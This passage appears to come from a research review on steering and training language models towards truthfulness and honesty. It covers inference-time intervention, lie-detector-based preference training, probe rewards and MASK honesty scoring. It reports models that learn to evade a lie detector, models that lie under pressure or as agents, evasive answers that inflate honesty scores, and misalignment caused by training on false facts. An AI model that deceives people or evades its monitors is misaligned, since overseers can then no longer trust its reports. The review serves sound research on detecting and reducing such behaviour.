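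The edits towards belief and common opinion both give 85 true answers, so a tester cannot tell them apart by accuracy, even though the model is always honest after the first and dishonest on 30 questions after the second. The scores are equal only because both groups have 15 questions. If the groups differed in size, the scores would differ too, but the tester would still need to know what the model believes to work out which edit produced which score.

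A gain in accuracy can be just as misleading. Suppose that before either edit, the model lies about 20 of the easy facts and otherwise says what it believes, so it gives 65 true answers and 80 honest ones. Both edits raise the number of true answers to 85, but the belief edit raises the number of honest answers to 100, while the common-opinion edit lowers it to 70.

### Why an edit cannot supply missing facts

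A truth edit can make all 100 answers true only if the activations contain the right answers to the 15 questions the model gets wrong. Steering adds the same vector for every question, so it cannot supply the fact that Budapest is the capital of Hungary. It can only change how later layers use what the model has already stored. A more elaborate edit could compare the direction's scores for "yes" and "no" on each question, but those scores are also computed from the activations. Gekhman and colleagues' probes picked out some correct answers that the models never gave, so an edit might recover a few of the 15.

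Developers could train the model on the correct answers, but then the facts would come from their labels and not from the direction. Such training may also have side effects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking or sport. The more wrong the answers were, the more often the model gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions. For mathematics, the share of such replies rose from 4 to over 60 per cent.

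They then trained copies of the model, each on a false version of one of 12 facts. Every copy asserted the false version. The copies whose activations still favoured the true version, according to a truth probe, tended to be the most misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another, though one fact did not fit the pattern. For 11 of the 12 facts, misalignment was lower when the training data described a world in which the false version was true than when the data came from instructions to assert the falsehood and never admit it.

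Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish a false update from a true one that contradicts its knowledge. Forcing a model to state truths it does not believe might therefore cause similar harm. They did not test this, because the model already favoured all the true versions they used. The probe results are also hard to reconcile. In the first experiment, misalignment rose as the probe became worse at distinguishing the trained answers from true ones, but in the second, misalignment was highest where the probe still favoured the truth.

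### Inference-time intervention

An early attempt to make models more truthful by steering came from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They used LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and two instruction-following models based on it, Alpaca and Vicuna. They fitted a probe to each head's output on true and false answers from TruthfulQA, and selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. As the model wrote its answer, they changed the output **a** of each selected head at every token:

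**a′** = **a** + ασ**θ**

Here **θ** is the mass-mean direction for that head, scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it. The chosen strength α was about 15, which shifted each selected head's output by about 15 standard deviations towards "true", far outside its usual range.

A model could get a perfect truthfulness score by always outputting "I have no comment", so the main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. All figures are percentages.

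| Model | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Truthful option ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 32.5 | 27.8 |
| Alpaca, steered | 66.6 | 65.1 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 | 51.5 | 33.3 |
| Vicuna, steered | 88.6 | 74.0 | 38.9 |

Dividing the second column by the first gives the share of informative answers, which barely changed for Alpaca but fell from about 93 to 84 per cent for Vicuna. Some of Vicuna's gain in truthfulness therefore came from giving fewer informative answers.

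Because TruthfulQA targets misconceptions, these gains are evidence against the direction encoding common opinion. They do not distinguish truth from belief, and they could also come from a direction for caution or for rejecting popular claims. The last column gives some support to that explanation. Steering doubled the share of Alpaca's written answers that were truthful, but it raised the rate at which Alpaca ranked a truthful answer first among fixed options by only four points.

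The same directions also slightly improved accuracy on other questions, and a tendency to reject popular claims would not explain that improvement. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on Natural Questions, from 89.6 to 91.1 on TriviaQA, and from 35.7 to 40.2 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

As in Marks and Tegmark's interventions, the mass-mean direction had the largest effect. It raised LLaMA-7B's main score from 30.5 to 42.3 per cent, compared with 34.8 for the logistic regression direction, 33.4 for CCS and 31.2 for a random direction. In another comparison, which used only 5 per cent of the questions to find the directions, steering reached 43.5 per cent. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt instead reached 49.5 per cent, and combining the two reached 51.4 per cent.

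Later work makes it harder to infer what the selected heads encode. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated the experiment on Alpaca with 16 heads. Li and colleagues' method worked much better on the heads with accurate probes than on random heads, which seemed to confirm that truth was located there. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads did about as well as the selected ones. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. For five of these, editing the single head worked as well as training the whole model, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

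An edit can therefore make a model more truthful even if the model doesn't represent truth at the place edited. The experiment varied the edit's location, not its direction, but the same caution applies to directions. In the 13B model Marks and Tegmark studied, even editing along a direction fitted to plausible text changed the model's true-or-false verdicts.

Other criticisms concern the method's performance in practice. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) argues that applying the same strength to every answer can turn correct answers into wrong ones, and gets higher TruthfulQA scores by steering only when a probe indicates a problem. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), which tests inference-time intervention among other methods, argues that an edit should also keep working in real use, not just on clean prompts. The original scores are also hard to compare with recent ones because, as *Distributional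 Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) notes, the GPT-3 models that graded the answers are no longer available.

### General and domain-specific directions

Ying and colleagues tested whether a direction that works in many domains is also a good one to steer along. They used Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions from a checked version of the SimpleQA dataset. Each question had a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, which they took from a different question. For each question, they computed

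diff = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

They then added a direction at layer 15 and measured how much this difference changed. On average, the domain-specific directions raised it by 0.05 and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If a correct answer starts out twice as probable as the wrong one, the increase makes it 2.10 times as probable and the decrease makes it 1.86 times as probable.

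The effects grew with the model's confidence in the correct answer, reaching about +0.10 and −0.11 on the questions where it was most confident. Where it initially favoured the wrong answer, steering changed almost nothing. Steering therefore strengthened the model's existing preferences but did not correct its mistakes, as one would expect if an edit cannot supply missing facts.

Ying and colleagues offer two explanations for why the general direction did harm. One is that it mixes factual truth with features related to sycophancy, while SimpleQA tests only facts. This fits their finding that the sycophancy direction did even more harm. The other is that the general direction may be a sum of domain-specific ones, and only the specific ones affect the output. This is less convincing, because a sum of directions that each help should also help. The method also removed the general directions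 before looking for specific ones, so the specific directions tested should be at right angles to the general one and cannot add up to it.

The benefit of the specific directions may have little to do with truth. They lowered the probability of the wrong answer but left that of the correct one unchanged. Since the wrong answers came from unrelated questions, many were probably implausible, and a direction that suppressed implausible text would have had the same effect. Wrong answers to which the model assigns high probability would make a better test.

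### Training with a lie detector

Developers can change a model's weights through training, using a probe to help decide which answers to reward, instead of steering the model each time it runs. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the background is that an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

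They fitted a logistic regression probe on 5 per cent of the examples and used it as a lie detector while labelling the rest. The labels imitated human raters who prefer deceptive answers unless the detector flags them. An undetected lie scored 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Under their formula, the simulated raters prefer an undetected lie to the truth with probability e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73, so training rewards the model for lies the detector misses.

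They compared two training methods. In *GRPO*, the model writes its own answers and receives rewards for them. In *DPO*, it learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. These results are from three of the trained models.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, more than 85 per cent of answers were deceptive when the detector caught less than about 70 per cent of lies. With DPO, the rate stayed below 25 per cent for realistic detectors. GRPO still produced honest models with a less accurate detector if the researchers strongly penalised the model for moving away from its starting point, a fairly honest chat model. Training against a detector can teach a model to evade it instead of being honest, and *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim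 and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this risk in a more realistic coding task.

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90 per cent of lies, training on fixed examples, keeping the model close to an honest starting point, and keeping a separate monitor out of training to check the result. They tested only one dataset and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the exact thresholds may not apply to other datasets or larger models.

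In this study, a lie is an answer that contradicts the prompt. The model has no other source of information about the invented company, so the truth, its belief and the prompt all agree. They would differ if the prompt contained a false claim about the world, such as that Bucharest is the capital of Hungary. A detector that responds to contradictions with the prompt might then flag "Budapest" as a lie. The study shows under what conditions training with a detector makes a model honest about its prompt, but not that the detector measures the model's beliefs.

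### Truth and honesty features as rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) developed this approach further in *Features as Rewards*, training Gemma-3-12B to deal with false claims in its own long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, labelled claims as supported or not, and the researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict these labels. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes, applied to a frozen copy of the original model, supplied the main part of the reward.

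The full system reduced false claims by 58 per cent. Of these 58 points, 35 came from inserting the corrections into the text while Gemma was still writing and 13 from the corrections themselves. Only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims. It still made about 63 claims per answer, as many as before, so this last reduction did not come simply from making fewer claims.

When the probes caught a false claim, Gemma corrected it properly 22 per cent of the time, retracted it properly 36 per cent and handled it badly 42 per cent. Proper retractions outnumbered proper corrections even though the training aimed for three attempted corrections to every two retractions. This again suggests that a model can learn to act on internal signs of uncertainty more easily than it can find the missing fact. But the probes were more complex than a weighted sum, so the result does not show that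 a single truth direction would make as good a reward.

Another approach is to change what a model relies on when it chooses an answer. A model may need to represent what its user thinks, for instance to explain a mistake, without basing its answer on it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, measured how strongly a model's preference between two answers depended on a direction for sycophancy, and penalised the square of this dependence in the training loss. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this reduced sycophancy and preserved general abilities. A linear probe fitted afterwards could still detect the concept. If the tests on misconceptions isolated a direction for common opinion, developers could penalise reliance on it in the same way, so that the model would still represent what people think but would not answer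 accordingly.

Training can also target a model's beliefs without using a direction. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an AI system proposed asking a model neutral questions and then training it to give the same answers under pressure. A simple version taught the model to ignore any text added to the question, including harmless instructions about format. The improved version used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, and trained the model to affirm the true statements and correct the false ones. According to the proposal, the model must therefore respond to truth, but if the statements are easy facts, it could equally be responding to its own beliefs or to common opinion.

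### Scoring honesty apart from accuracy

To find out whether an edit made a model more honest, testers need to compare its statements with its beliefs. The MASK benchmark does this with 1,500 examples. Each pairs a prompt that pressures the model to state a falsehood with neutral questions about the same fact. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the six types of pressure include asking the model to defend an earlier lie, to invent statistics and to continue a draft that contains falsehoods.

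Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. Another language model extracts the answers. The tested model counts as accurate if its neutral answers match the facts, and as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts those answers. Among 27 models from 2025 and earlier, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Later results vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b an honesty score of 88.3 per cent, counting only cases where the tester could identify what the model knew, and gives the other models in its comparison scores of around 45 per cent.

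Several edits have improved honesty on this benchmark. Ren and colleagues trained models to move their activations in the direction that separates honest prompts from dishonest ones. This raised honesty by 6.6 percentage points in Llama-2-7B and 13.1 in Llama-2-13B, while a system prompt asking for honesty raised it by 12.2 and 8.8 points respectively. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three steering methods raised the honesty of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6 per cent to between 75.5 and 81.2 per cent, with smaller gains on invented statistics than on well-known facts. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with probes for deception and kept updating the probes as the model changed. The model became more honest and largely kept its general abilities.

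Some of these edits compare honest behaviour with dishonest behaviour instead of true statements with false ones, so the direction they use is not a truth direction. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) also compares honest and dishonest behaviour, and its steering made 121 of 216 deceptive runs by AI agents honest. This kind of direction may be better for making models honest, because it could, in principle, leave later layers to supply whatever the model believes. Making statements seem true does not indicate which answer the model should give.

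Evasive answers can inflate the MASK score, because it is the share of responses that are not lies. Suppose a model gives 40 honest answers, 40 lies and 20 evasions, for a score of 60 per cent. If an edit turns 30 of the lies into evasions, the score rises to 90 per cent, although the number of honest answers stays the same. Testers should therefore also report the share of responses that are explicitly honest.

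The problem is harder if the edit also changes the neutral answers. In the 100-question example, a model edited towards common opinion would give the public's answer both under pressure and when asked neutrally. Comparing the two would give an honesty score of 100 per cent, although only 70 answers match what the model believed before the edit. Testers should compare the edited model's statements under pressure with both models' neutral answers. If the edited model's accuracy on misconceptions has also fallen, the edit has probably moved it towards common opinion.

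### Retesting the edited model

The tests that help identify what a direction encodes are also useful after an edit.

| Test | What to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Whether Paris is in France, and whether it is true that Paris is not in France | The model says "yes" to both |
| Misconceptions | Questions on which the original model disagreed with the public | The model now agrees with the public |
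| Roles | The same question in character and out of character | The model gives the character's view as its own, or can no longer play the part |
| Long conversations | The same questions after many turns of one-sided argument, and after unrelated talk of the same length | The edit has less effect, or the opposite effect |

Playing a role is not lying. MASK leaves out obvious role-play for a similar reason. The test of roles therefore has two warning signs. One is that the model can no longer voice Aristotle, which means the edit has gone too far. The other is that the model doesn't say what it believes when the user sincerely asks. The test of long conversations matters especially for steering, since the same vector can push answers in opposite directions at different points in a conversation.

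Testers should repeat these checks with probes as well as questions, using both the original probe and a newly fitted one, as in Jayabahu's game. The original probe may no longer match the truth direction after an edit. Sturgeon and colleagues found that training which caused emergent misalignment rotated this direction, while training on historical characters caused no comparable rotation.

An honesty edit should also leave unrelated choices unchanged. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) checks this by asking whether the model should choose blue or red as its favourite colour, and treats changes in such answers as a sign that the edit is too broad. If the edit involves training, testers need a control model with the same amount of ordinary training. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), models trained on an ordinary chat dataset that wasn't designed to promote honesty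 also got high honesty scores.

Finally, testers should look for misaligned answers on subjects unrelated to the edit, because checking the training data is not enough. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compared their two ways of training in a false fact, neither filters for harmful content nor measurements of traits such as dishonesty in the model's activations predicted which dataset would cause more misalignment.
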